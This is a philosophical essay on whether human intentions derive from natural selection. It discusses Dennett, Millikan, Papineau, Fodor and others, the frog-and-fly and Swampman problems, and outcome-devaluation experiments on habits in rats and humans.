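Dennett argued that anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really plans or decides anything, however intelligently it behaves. But on Richard Dawkins's account, people are "survival machines" that evolved because they preserved genes. If the robot's aims are merely derived because it exists to serve its owner, then ours are merely derived too. If we insist that our aims are real despite this origin, we can't dismiss the robot's aims because it was made to serve someone. Dennett concluded that human intentionality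 is both real and derived.

Dennett recognised an obvious weakness in this argument. The robot's owner has real purposes, but genes can't want or plan anything, so it is hard to see how real purposes could derive from theirs. He answered that our purposes derive from natural selection, which favours designs for reasons without representing those reasons. He thought this was an advantage, because if every purpose had to come from an earlier mind, we could never explain where purposes began.

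### Which purpose was the real one?

Suppose the robot uses up the sleeper's last reserves of power to rescue an ally. If we ask an engineer what the robot is for, she will say it is for protecting the sleeper, because nobody would have built it otherwise. If we ask her what it is trying to do, she will say it is trying to rescue its ally, because that best predicts what it will do next. On Dennett's view both answers are correct, and there need not be any further fact about which purpose is the real one.

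The couple who use contraception are in a similar position. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they want sex without a pregnancy. Even if all their aims derive from natural selection, it doesn't follow that they secretly want to reproduce, just as the robot doesn't secretly want to save the sleeper. Dennett says people can learn to ignore the preservation of their genes and decide for themselves what matters most.

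In these cases the two descriptions answer different questions, so Buller or Pinker could accept both. Dennett's view is more distinctive when two interpretations give different answers to the same question. For example, the dieter may want to lose weight but give in to temptation, or he may mainly want to think of himself as someone who is trying to lose weight. If each interpretation predicts what he eats and says about equally well, a realist will say that one of them must still be right. In Dennett's view, when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. But he thought there was an objective fact about which cases are like this.

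We therefore can't choose whichever interpretation we like. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat's mechanism could equally well control the speed of a train, so very little about it makes its states about temperature. If we give it eyes to see people shivering and let it shop around for fuel, far fewer interpretations will fit. Because people are much more complicated than thermostats, he thought radically different interpretations of the same person would hardly ever work equally well. We can predict the behaviour of the man at the conference dinner better by assuming that he wants status than by accepting his denial, so on Dennett's view too we have good reason to say that he wants it.

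### Original intentionality

John Searle would reject Dennett's comparison of people with the robot. He writes in *The Construction of Social Reality*, quoted in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, that functions "are never intrinsic but are always observer relative". On this view, natural selection has no purposes from which ours could derive, and keeping out grit is the function of a blink only because people who value eyes describe it that way. When the patient blinks at the eye drop, the only real purpose involved is hers.

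Searle's view is the clearest alternative to Dennett's. Searle can accept the whole history of the blink reflex and deny only that this history amounts to a purpose. But he then needs another way to explain why the patient's intention is about her eye. According to Dennett, Searle relies on introspection, the idea that a person can simply tell what she means. That is plausible for the patient, but less so for someone who is jealous without knowing it.

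Fodor also wanted an account of mental content that didn't depend on evolution. Fred Dretske was more willing to use functions, but he wanted them to be independent of anyone's purposes in assigning them. He thought learning could provide such functions. If a robot learned from experience, its states could acquire meaning for the robot itself, whatever its makers had in mind. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality in this way but could not have it when it was first made.

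This is a good answer to the story of the robot, because it explains how something built to serve another's purposes could come to have its own. However, on Dretske's theory a state can be mistaken only after learning has fixed its meaning. Fodor objected that any line between learning and later use would be arbitrary. Dennett added that learning works by trial and error, as natural selection does. If trial and error can give a state a meaning within one lifetime, he saw no reason why it couldn't do so over many generations.

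### Natural selection and designers

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that Dennett's comparison misunderstands how natural selection works. If our intentionality derives from selection, selection must at least help explain why we have it. But the philosopher Elliott Sober held that selection only eliminates organisms and doesn't explain the traits of those that remain. Suppose a female is born with a useful mutation, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her daughter has the trait because she inherited the mutation from her mother, and her uncle's death seems irrelevant.

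Karen Neander disagreed with Sober about selection that builds on its earlier results, and she seems right about complicated traits. An eye requires many mutations, which are much more likely to come together in one animal if selection has already spread the earlier ones. Nanay claims only that Dennett's argument depends on the outcome of this dispute, not that Sober has won it.

Nanay adds that something can help to explain a trait without the trait deriving from it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but we wouldn't say its colour derives from that. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is for, whereas to explain what a heart is for, we have to say that earlier hearts spread because they pumped blood and that this organ is of the same kind.

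Nanay asks what makes a trait the same kind of thing as the earlier traits that are supposed to explain its function. If the answer is that they share a function, the explanation is circular. Appearance can't be the answer either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared ancestry is more promising but too broad, because an eagle's wing shares its ancestry with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is a different kind of thing. Counting only recent ancestors would exclude the foreleg, but Nanay thinks we can't say how recent they must be without asking when selection began to favour a different effect, which again relies on function.

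The circle may be avoidable, because we don't have to classify the wing before we explain it. We can ask which effects have kept such limbs in existence over, say, the last million years. The answer will include flying but not walking, whether or not a wing and a foreleg are the same kind of thing. The choice of period is somewhat arbitrary, but it will rarely change the answer.

A more serious difference is that the robot's designer had a purpose in mind and natural selection did not. So when we call human intentionality derived, we can only mean that what our thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside us. This is enough to challenge the idea that a person has special authority about what she means, because the meaning of the coin detector's state changed without any change inside the detector. But it doesn't follow that there are sometimes no facts about what she means.

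### Millikan's reply

Millikan accepts that people's purposes come from selection and rejects the idea that people have special authority about what they mean, but she thinks that most of the facts about purpose and meaning don't depend on interpretation. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she says that Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, so that we interpret natural selection much as we interpret one another. Millikan thinks the design stance is more basic.

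Millikan argues that a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we assume that something designed the creature to act sensibly, whether natural selection or a maker who was a product of natural selection. She compares this to seeing only the corner of a sheet of paper, where some ink marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought it was a map.

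This argument explains why we are entitled to rely on the intentional stance, and Dennett could agree with much of it, but it doesn't yet show that people's purposes are determinate. Dennett often appealed to W. V. Quine, who argued that there may be several equally good ways to interpret what someone says and thinks. If a woman walks to the bakery, we can say that she wants bread. We can also say that she wants stamps and thinks the bakery is a post office, as long as we change what we say about many of her other beliefs.

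Millikan replies that selected functions can't be indeterminate in this way, because natural selection has no beliefs for us to reinterpret. Either blinking spread because it kept things out of eyes or it didn't. We may be unable to find out, but "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." Her reply depends on there being facts about which of a trait's effects it was selected for, and Fodor came to deny that there are such facts.

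She grants that some functions can be unclear. The peacock's tail is probably a compromise between flying and attracting mates, and a sense organ that serves two needs might carry an ambiguous message. But one unclear function doesn't make all the others unclear.

The panda's thumb shows how Dennett's and Millikan's views differ. It evolved from a wrist bone, and pandas now use it as a thumb. Dennett holds that it is no more really a wrist bone than a thumb, and that the most we can say is that treating it as a thumb makes good sense of it. Millikan holds that a trait with a new role is generally under selection for that role now, so its function is unclear at most during the transition. Her view seems better here, because she explains what would make a claim about the trait's function true.

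It is harder to say who is right about the dieter. Millikan doesn't think every state that influences behaviour has a definite content. Some may have none, especially if a person's mental mechanisms are working outside the conditions they evolved for. So she and Dennett could both conclude there is no fact about exactly what the dieter wants. Dennett would base this on how well the rival interpretations predict the dieter's behaviour, whereas Millikan would base it on the design and history of his mind.

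### Having a reason

If natural selection, as well as people, can provide reasons for behaviour, we need some way to tell whether an organism has a reason or merely acts in line with it. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This gets rid of its rivals for food, but the cuckoo surely has no idea of that. A cold-blooded murderer who gets rid of a rival knows what he is doing and why. Dennett thought there was a vast difference between the two, but he asked to what extent a creature has a reason, not just whether it has one.

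Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, defends this approach by comparing engineers. A dull engineer may use a design just because it occurs to him, while a brilliant one sees the reasons for and against it. Many engineers fall between these two, and Dennett sees no point at which an engineer begins to have reasons.

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Jonathan Bennett argues for a stricter test. He holds that we have to study an animal's responses to whole classes of situations, because nobody can interpret a single episode. As Dennett describes the test, we may attribute a concept to an animal if we need that concept to say what the situations in which it acts have in common. Suppose a bird pretends to be injured when she sees a fox, a snake or a man with a basket, but not when she sees a cow or a caged fox. If nothing in how these things look or sound explains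 the difference, we have some reason to say that she is responding to danger to her chicks. We would not have that reason if she pretended to be injured whenever something large moved nearby.

Dennett objected that what one theorist calls a concept, another may call a list of separate reflexes. But he agreed with Bennett that a hypothesis about how an animal evolved, or what it has learned, can make us confident that it will respond appropriately in new situations. We can then watch what it does in one. For example, if a bird trails her wing and a fox keeps walking towards the nest, she will probably carry on as before if the behaviour is a fixed reflex, but she should move closer to the fox or try something else if she is trying to draw it away.

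An animal needn't be able to state its reasons. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that a reason can be an animal's own if it is connected with the animal's other reasons and if the animal can make mistakes. This doesn't require concepts that the animal can use to reason about every subject. A bird might therefore have reasons for protecting her chicks even if she can't use what she knows for anything else.

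The same approach distinguishes the patient's reflex from her intention. She blinks whether the drop contains medicine or dirty water. Telling her which it is won't change the reflex, but it may well change whether she tries to hold her eye open. So Dennett can say that helping the medicine in is her reason and keeping out grit is not, without claiming that only one is a real purpose.

Millikan gives two examples that test this approach. William insults everyone he wants to impress by belittling their achievements next to his own. James wins people over by admiring their children and pets, but he admires them because he adores all children and animals. We can predict these effects reliably, yet William doesn't intend to insult anyone and James doesn't intend to win anyone over. If we assumed that James wanted people to like him, we would usually predict his behaviour correctly. We would go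 wrong when he met the dog of someone he hoped never to see again, because he would admire that dog too.

Dennett can use this evidence as well as Millikan can. They would disagree only about a man who behaved exactly like someone who wants people to like him, in every situation he could face. Dennett would say that he does want people to like him. Millikan could still ask what the mechanisms that produce his behaviour evolved or learned to do.

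## Does the content of an intention itself come from selection?

Buller wanted to separate what a desire evolved to do from what the person who has it wants. Millikan's theory makes this difficult because, on her view, selection helps determine what an intention is about. If Millikan is right, we can't work out what the patient at the eye clinic intends before considering evolved functions, since the patient's intention is about her eye partly because of those functions. Writers who look for hidden aims might then argue that if functions fix what desires are for, and every desire evolved because it helped people have offspring, perhaps every desire is really a desire for offspring.

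Teleosemantic theories hold that the content of a mental state depends on selected functions. The problem they address doesn't depend on evolution. When the dieter wants a slice of cake, some state of his brain is about cake, and it isn't obvious what makes it so. His desire can't be for everything it brings about, because it also brings about crumbs on the plate and a heavier dieter, and he wanted neither. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, calls this problem "disjunctivitis", because defining a desire by all its effects implies that the dieter wants cake or crumbs or extra weight. He proposes instead that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it, or to favour the ability to form desires of that type. The dieter's desire is not for crumbs, because making crumbs never helped his ancestors.

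### One desire and its chain of effects

Effects that did help people's ancestors are harder to rule out. In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury explains why with an example she credits to Papineau. A desire for something sweet leads a woman to eat something sweet. That puts sugar into her body, which gives her energy, which helps her to survive and pass on her genes. Selection favoured the desire because it had all these effects often enough, so each is one of its functions. This leaves open which of them she wants.

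Suppose we took the last effect as the content, because selection ultimately depends on it. Thirst, jealousy and a sweet tooth would then all have the same content, and we couldn't explain why a thirsty man goes to the tap and a cold man to the fire. It would also follow that the couple who use contraception want a child whenever they want sex.

Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish version of a 1998 paper, imagines creatures he calls super-brains, who really do desire only to reproduce. A super-brain might want ice cream as a means to reproduce, but would stop wanting it on learning that it didn't help. People aren't like this. Papineau remarks that he goes on drinking beer after learning that it only hinders his reproductive success. He thinks selection gave us a range of more immediate goals because our ancestors couldn't have worked out what would leave them the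 most descendants in each situation.

Papineau borrows an idea from Karen Neander to explain how a desire can be for one of these nearer goals. She imagined a mountain antelope with a trait that alters its haemoglobin. This lets the antelope take up more oxygen, so it can live higher up, where there is more food, and so have more young. Neander accepted that all of these effects are functions of the trait. But if an antelope fails to take up more oxygen, the fault may lie in its lungs. We can be sure that the trait itself has failed only if the haemoglobin is unaltered. Neander concluded that altering haemoglobin is the trait's specific function, and that it shares its other functions with the rest of the animal.

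We can apply the same test to the desire for something sweet.

| Effect of the desire | What may be at fault if this effect doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| She eats something sweet | The desire itself |
| Sugar enters her body | The drink, which contains an artificial sweetener |
| Her cells get energy | An illness that stops her using the sugar |
| She survives | An infection or a car accident |
| She has children | Infertility, or a decision not to have any |

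Papineau argues in *Is Representation Rife?* that the desire for sex has the functions of leading to sex, to conception and to healthy offspring. If conception doesn't follow, however, the cause may be a problem with the reproductive organs rather than with the desire. Sex is the only one of these results that the desire itself is responsible for producing, so he concludes that the desire is for sex.

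The first row of the table is less secure than the others. The woman may eat nothing sweet because the shops are shut, or because she has mistaken the salt for sugar, even if nothing is wrong with her desire. The test works better if we ask where the desire's contribution ends. Her desire can lead her to try another shop, or to spit out the salt and try the other jar. Once she has eaten the cake, her desire no longer affects whether the sugar reaches her cells.

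Millikan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On her theory, a desire works as an instruction to other parts of the mind, and different instructions produce different results according to a rule that selection has preserved. Ryder and colleagues illustrate such a rule with the part of the brain that controls movement, where changes in the brain's state produce corresponding changes in the position of the limbs. Similarly, if the woman had wanted something salty, she would have gone for crisps instead of cake. Ryder and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a beaver's tail slap represents danger and not oxygen. Other beavers need oxygen to escape, but the time and place of a slap vary with the danger. Offspring are like the oxygen, because both of the woman's possible desires evolved by contributing to offspring, but what she eats varies with what she wants.

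Both answers assume that we know which system a desire belongs to. Papineau saw that if we count the desire for sex as part of a larger system for conceiving children, then a man's beliefs about possible sexual partners become beliefs about possible co-parents. At first he simply insisted that only the system of beliefs and desires should count. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gave a better reason in a discussion of frogs, and it seems to apply to people too. We can explain how sex leads to conception without mentioning why the couple had sex. We need the desire only to explain how they came to have sex, so it belongs to the smaller system of beliefs and desires.

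### An intention never to have children

Wanting sweet things generally helped people leave descendants, but a woman who intends never to have children is a harder case for teleosemantics. None of her ancestors carried out such an intention, or she wouldn't exist. Her intention therefore can't have got its function the way her blink reflex did, which was by being a copy of earlier reflexes that helped her ancestors reproduce.

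An intention could still have a derived function, like the colours of Millikan's chameleon. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the general function of matching whatever surface the chameleon is on. On a branch with green and brown blotches, it therefore acquires the more specific function of producing green and brown blotches. The blotches in turn get their own function from the mechanism, which is to hide the chameleon on that branch.

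The ability to form intentions may have evolved in a similar way. People who could settle on an outcome and work towards it did better than people who couldn't, because the outcomes they settled on were mostly things like food, shelter and allies. Their descendants inherited a general ability to settle on an outcome based on what they wanted and believed, and to bring it about, rather than a fixed list of outcomes. The function of this ability is to bring about whatever the intention represents, much as the function of the chameleon's mechanism is to match whatever is underneath the animal.

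The woman's wants and beliefs play the same role as the branch. She likes her work and her quiet flat, has never enjoyed the company of small children, and knows that contraception is reliable, so she forms the intention to have no children. The function of that intention, which it gets from the ability that produced it, is to keep her from having any. It performs this function when it leads her to make an appointment with her doctor. So an ability that evolved because it helped people to reproduce can produce an intention whose function is to prevent reproduction.

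As Kingsbury explains the theory, a product inherits any functions its producer has beyond making it. If the ability to form intentions also has the function of helping people reproduce, the woman's intention inherits that function. It would then have two conflicting functions, preventing children and contributing to them.

Millikan can accept this. Every intention has the second function, so it can't be what makes this one an intention to have no children. A chameleon's colour can likewise do its specific job of hiding the animal and thereby defeat the further purpose of keeping it alive. Suppose a gardener who would have spared the chameleon fails to see it and prunes the branch it is sitting on. This happens without any malfunction in the chameleon, and the woman's case need not involve one either.

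Papineau describes a belief with two conflicting functions. Cuthbert Coward would rather stay unhurt than win a battle. Selection may have disposed people like him to believe, just before a fight, that they won't be injured, because those who ran away lost the spoils. If Cuthbert believes this, he fights and gets hurt, so the belief serves its special function by being false. But its content is still that he won't be injured, because the normal function of beliefs is to help people get what they want, and he gets what he wants only if this one is true. As with the woman's intention, not every function of the state determines its content.

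### The frog and the fly

All of this assumes that there are facts about which of a trait's effects selection favoured it for. Fodor argues against that assumption in *Against Darwinism*, using the example of frogs, which snap at flies. In a frog's natural surroundings, nearly all small black moving things are flies, so a frog that snaps at flies catches as much food as one that snaps at small black moving things. Fodor concludes that selection can't favour either behaviour over the other.

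Intentions can distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things. A child may intend to catch a fly without intending to catch a small black thing, even if every small black thing in the room is a fly. Fodor illustrates how a selector could make such a distinction with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, so she gets elaborate roots too. But she selects for the price and not for the roots, because she has the price in mind. Natural selection, as Fodor points out, has "nothing in mind when it selects among frogs." So if we say that selection favoured snapping *for* catching flies, we are either treating selection as a mind, in which case it can't explain what minds are, or making a distinction we aren't entitled to.

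Godfrey-Smith replied in *It Got Eaten*, a review of the book in which Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed this argument. He asks us to imagine animals whose skin colour always goes with the colour of some unseen internal part. Animals with the wrong skin colour stand out, and predators eat them. We can say of one dead animal that it died because of its skin colour and that its internal colour made no difference. The same can be true of a thousand animals. The internal colour becomes more or less common along with the skin colour, but only the skin colour affects which animals survive. If the word "selection" suggests that somebody is choosing, we can describe the same events without it.

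Elliott Sober also answered Fodor by saying that selection for a trait depends on what the trait causes. He had illustrated the idea many years earlier with a child's toy in which balls drop through holes that get smaller at each level. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Alex Rosenberg argued instead that if Fodor's reasoning is valid, we should keep Darwin's theory and give up the idea that thoughts have determinate contents. That would be a lot to give up, and Godfrey-Smith and Sober give us good reason to think we don't have to, since nobody in their examples needs to have the successful trait in mind.

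Their replies don't quite settle what the frog's state represents, however. The colour of an animal's insides had no effect, but the blackness of flies set off the frog's snap, and the nourishment in them fed the frog. Both properties were causes, and philosophers have disagreed about which matters for content. Neander said that the state represents a small black thing. Millikan said that it represents food, since an inedible fly would do the frog no good and any other edible insect would do just as well. Papineau first thought that the state had no definite content, because frogs lack beliefs and desires, and later decided that it represents a flying insect. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, but counts it among the objections that nobody has answered satisfactorily.

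A version of the problem arises when people want something sweet. For our ancestors a sweet taste nearly always meant sugar, much as a small black thing nearly always means a fly, but artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the sugar. If the dieter drinks a diet cola and enjoys it, he would say that he got what he wanted. This fits Neander's treatment of the frog, because the dieter's desire worked properly and only the drink lacked sugar. The case is more awkward for Papineau, who thinks that a healthy frog still fails if it catches a speck of dirt, because only insects ever benefited frogs. By the same reasoning, only sugar ever benefited the dieter's ancestors, so his desire would be for sugar and the cola would leave it unsatisfied. Papineau could reply that eating something sweet is the first result the desire aims at, but he grants that catching a small black thing also comes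 before catching a fly.

Intentions are easier for teleosemantics than cravings in this respect, because people build them out of concepts. A marathon runner who intends to take in some sugar before a race will put the diet cola back when she reads the label. She learned her concept of sugar partly from labels and biology lessons, and her concept of sweetness from tasting things. Papineau suggests that learning can give each concept its own function, because we keep the ways of thinking that work. Thoughts built from different concepts can then differ even when the things they describe always occur together. Even if every animal with a heart also has blood, a child can intend to draw a heart without intending to include any blood in the picture. This is a promising answer to Fodor, but it is only a sketch until someone shows in detail how learning fixes what a concept is about.

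### A duplicate without a history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, molecules from the mud form an exact copy of the patient at the eye clinic. Donald Davidson told a story like this in 1987, and philosophers call the copy Swampman. The copy goes to the clinic and asks for eye drops. She blinks as the dropper comes near, apologises, and asks the nurse to try again.

On Millikan's definition, the copy's blink doesn't have the function of keeping out grit, because it wasn't reproduced from earlier blinks that did so. She doesn't intend to keep her eye open either, because nothing about her has the right kind of history. So she has no conflict between reflex and intention, although the nurse would notice no difference between her and the patient.

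Millikan accepts this consequence and compares the duplicate to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for gold, and they would make the same kind of mistake if they attributed purposes to the duplicate. She adds that nothing nearly as complicated as a person has ever come about without a history of selection, so in practice we can rely on appearances. But she would deny that such a duplicate had purposes even if one existed.

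Papineau instead defends teleosemantics as a discovery about the thinkers that actually exist, like the discovery that water is H₂O. On this view, imagining Swampman is no more an objection to teleosemantics than imagining water made of something else is an objection to chemistry. But he admits that if Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false, because selection would no longer be common to all thinkers. This is easier to believe than Millikan's answer, but it gives less support to the idea that intentions need a history. Perhaps selection only explains how intentions came to exist.

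Papineau replies to this objection with a comparison. Someone could insist that a watch is anything that keeps good time, whether or not anybody designed it. But every actual watch had a designer, and we can't easily understand its mechanism without asking what the designer meant each part to do. He sees nothing to gain from leaving history out. This is a good reason to study history, but not to think that having a purpose depends on history. If a watch formed by accident and kept good time, its owner would have no reason to replace it.

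Lalor takes a middle position in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998), arguing that content depends on a structure persisting for a reason, and that Swampman's states can come to meet this condition. On such a view, the patient's copy might have no intentions when she first sits up in the swamp, but acquire them as some of her habits persist because they work. This is more plausible than denying that she ever intends anything, but it still seems odd that her first request for eye drops would mean nothing if her tenth meant exactly what the patient's does.

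*The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* also objects that mistakes happen to individuals. If one person sees a rope as a snake and another doesn't, the explanation must lie in how the two differ now, not in the history of their species. Millikan can accept this, since a diseased heart also differs from a healthy one in its present condition. But on her view we need history to say why the difference counts as a failure.

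### What would settle the question

The new argument for hidden aims fails whether or not content needs a history. One function of the mechanisms that produce desires and intentions is to help people reproduce, and the argument depends on equating this function with the content of every state those mechanisms produce. Teleosemantics does not support this step, since on every version discussed here, the content of the woman's intention is that she have no children.

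We could show that content doesn't need a history by finding a theory that gives every desire the right content without one. Papineau examines two candidates. The first is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and a man may stop wanting a job because he didn't get it. The second is that a desire is for whatever result makes us more likely to repeat what we did to get it. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never wanted to go there for its own sake. This objection is weaker, because he may well be more likely to go there the next time he wants chocolate, and that may be all the theory needs. A better version of either theory might succeed, and Smith would then be right that intentions don't get their purposes from selection.

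It would also help to find cases in which a desire's history and its present behaviour suggest different contents. Papineau imagines a woman who keeps going to a certain spot in a park without knowing why. It might be for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere. He thinks there is a fact about which of these has sustained her desire, and that this is what she wants. Suppose it was the flowers, and the gardeners dig them up. If she stops coming, her history and her behaviour both suggest that she wanted the flowers. But she may keep coming for years, leave whenever a school party arrives, and take no interest in the new flower beds by the gate. We would then say that she wants the quiet. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that the quiet has now rewarded her for long enough to give the desire a new function. To test that answer, we would have to look at her first few visits after the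 flowers had gone, before the desire could have acquired that function.

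## What evidence shows that a function is also a person's goal?

If the woman in the park comes for the flowers, she should stop coming once she has seen the bare beds. We can test any supposed goal in the same way. We find a case in which the behaviour no longer achieves the goal, make sure the person knows this, and see whether the behaviour changes. A commuter who catches the 8.15 to be at work by nine will stop taking it when a new timetable makes it arrive at 9.30.

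A selected function doesn't bring this flexibility. People evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and they still have it now that chocolate is cheap and eating too much harms them. In his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such a trait to a cross-head screwdriver, which doesn't change shape when its owner needs to turn a different kind of screw. He sharply distinguishes what a brain works out for itself from what evolution produced long ago. A person who has worked out that rudeness impresses people can reconsider when he is among people who dislike it, but natural selection can't change a trait within anyone's lifetime.

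A function is more likely to be a person's goal if they adjust their behaviour when it stops serving that function, and less likely if they carry on unchanged. Neither inference is safe by itself. They may carry on because they haven't understood that the behaviour no longer works, or because it also serves some other goal.

### Why managers are rude

In 2009, Yudkowsky discussed the claim that managers are rude to their subordinates in order to signal high status. On one reading, rudeness is an adaptation that spread because it signalled status among our ancestors, but it is unconnected to anything a manager wants now. He might be ruder when attractive women are watching, without noticing it, and just as rude in anonymous posts online, where rudeness can't raise anyone's opinion of him. On the other reading, he wants status, consciously or not, and expects rudeness to show that he has it.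 The style of rudeness should then vary between cultures, as clothes do, and he should be rudest in front of the people he most wants to impress.

The predictions about anonymity and culture are useful, but the one about women isn't, because a man who is ruder when attractive women are watching may simply want to impress them. To test whether the manager wants status, we need a case in which the audience's opinion of shouting changes. If he moves to a firm where he knows everyone thinks that only incompetent managers shout, a desire for status should lead him to stop shouting and find another way to look important. If he keeps shouting, status may never have been his goal, or he may want it but be unable to control his temper.

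Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* with Simler, accepted the distinction but was less eager to use it. He thought that most actions combine strategies evolution built in, strategies the brain works out consciously, and strategies it works out unconsciously. We often don't know how much each contributes, so he wanted words that leave the question open. Yudkowsky answered that he could distinguish two hypotheses without knowing which was true. If we say only that something has "optimized" rudeness for showing status, we can't even predict whether anonymity will increase or reduce the rudeness.

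Yudkowsky is right that the vaguer claim predicts very little. But if Hanson is right about the mixture, we should expect a good deal of behaviour to adjust only partway. Fear of heights is an example. People acquire it easily, presumably because falls killed some of our ancestors. It depends partly on how dangerous a person believes a cliff is, but a bad fall can leave someone afraid of heights that she knows are harmless. A woman who has read that the glass floor of a viewing tower is safe may still shake as she walks onto it. What she read influenced her decision to walk out but did not stop her legs from shaking. There is no single answer to whether she was behaving flexibly, so it is better to test one response at a time.

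### A sugar pellet that makes a rat ill

Psychologists have a laboratory version of the test called outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. In a comparison group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times, so the rats had no reason to avoid the pellets.

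In the final stage of such experiments, the rats go back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and it would press less for the same reason that the man with the smiling friend would gradually blink less if she stopped smiling. Without pellets, a rat has grounds to press less only if it combines two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

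Rats with moderate training do press less. After extensive training, however, they keep pressing for pellets they no longer want (summarised in de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Psychologists conclude that the rats first pressed to get pellets, but that pressing became a habit triggered by the sight of the lever and the box alone.

The lever presses also show the difference between functions and goals more clearly than most human examples do. In Millikan's sense, pressing the lever has the function of getting pellets after both brief and long training, because pellets are what rewarded it. But only the briefly trained rats behave as though pellets were their goal. Even someone who knew the behaviour's function and its complete history of reward would still need the spoiled-pellet test to find out whether a rat had the goal.

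A rat may also fail the test through ignorance. In other experiments, researchers trained hungry rats to work for one of two rewards, then tested them when they were thirsty. Which reward the rats had worked for affected their behaviour only if they had already had a chance to consume both while thirsty. Without that experience, they did not seem to know which reward was worth more to them when thirsty. If we had seen only the inexperienced rats, we might have wrongly concluded that they were working out of habit.

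### Do people overtrain like rats?

The man who reaches for his buzzing phone when he has resolved to read seems to act from habit, like the overtrained rat, but researchers have found such habits surprisingly hard to produce in people in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported doing so in 2009 with 31 people, who pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack and then ate one until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days were less affected and kept pressing.

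De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training makes people less flexible, and failed each time. In one experiment, students could avoid an electric shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side when a warning appeared. One group had two training trials with each warning and another had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. Pressing in response to the warning for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other warning, and the longer training made no significant difference. In a second version, which used a loud noise instead of a shock, some people had 96 trials with each warning over two days, and they adjusted about as well as people who had only four.

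Two of the five experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In the second of these, people who trained for three days pressed the keys about 11,400 times on average, compared with about 2,100 times for people who trained for one day. Both groups cut back by a similar amount on the snack they had just filled up on.

Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, report that the amount of training had no significant effect at any site. In exploratory analyses, they found signs of two kinds of participant, those who adjusted and those who didn't. They suggested that some people, especially those under more stress, form habits so quickly that one day of training is enough.

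Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, doubt that these were habits. A woman who is full of popcorn may still want to earn some to eat later. She may think the experimenters want a high score, or press the key because there is nothing else to do. In each case, pressing serves a goal she has. Their own experiment used money instead of snacks, so a devalued reward became a loss. Most of the 107 students they analysed stopped working for it, however long they had trained. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data, they found that the less eating a snack had put people off it, the more likely they were to keep pressing for it.

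This seems a better explanation than very fast habits, because it accounts for who kept pressing. *Kicking the habit* (2018) had raised a similar doubt about another set of experiments, in which people knew more about the outcomes of their actions than the original tests suggested. That knowledge could have guided behaviour that looked habitual.

Experimenters can also keep the reward equally attractive but change how the action affects the chance of getting it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people for three days to press a key when a shape appeared. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and waiting earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but waiting earned them 90% of the time. In the first of three experiments, people went from pressing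 at nearly every opportunity to pressing at fewer than four in ten. Pressing fell equally for a shape they had trained with in 24 two-minute sessions and for one they had trained with in six. But participants' ratings of what their presses achieved varied widely, so some seem not to have realised that pressing had become the worse choice, and they would have had no reason to stop.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave a habitual response when they had to react very fast, but the same people could respond according to their goals when they had longer to prepare. This effect may depend on the task. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that time pressure had different effects in a devaluation test and in a test in which familiar signals called for new responses.

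Adults do have habits, but when a person keeps doing something that no longer serves a goal, we should be slower to conclude that he never had the goal. He may not have learned that the situation changed, or he may not have had time to adjust. He may also have had a second goal all along.

### Sex after the link with conception is broken

Couples who use contraception are in much the same position as the people in Molinero's test. Sex is as attractive as before, but it no longer leads to a child. They know this, they have usually had plenty of time to think about it, and they keep having sex.

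A couple trying for a baby work out when the woman is likely to ovulate, and if a doctor tells them they have the days wrong, they change the days. If they learn that one of them is infertile, they may go to a clinic or apply to adopt. Their responses to information about conception show that conception is their goal. Sexual desire has the same selected function in couples who aren't trying to conceive, so the function can't be what makes conception this couple's goal.

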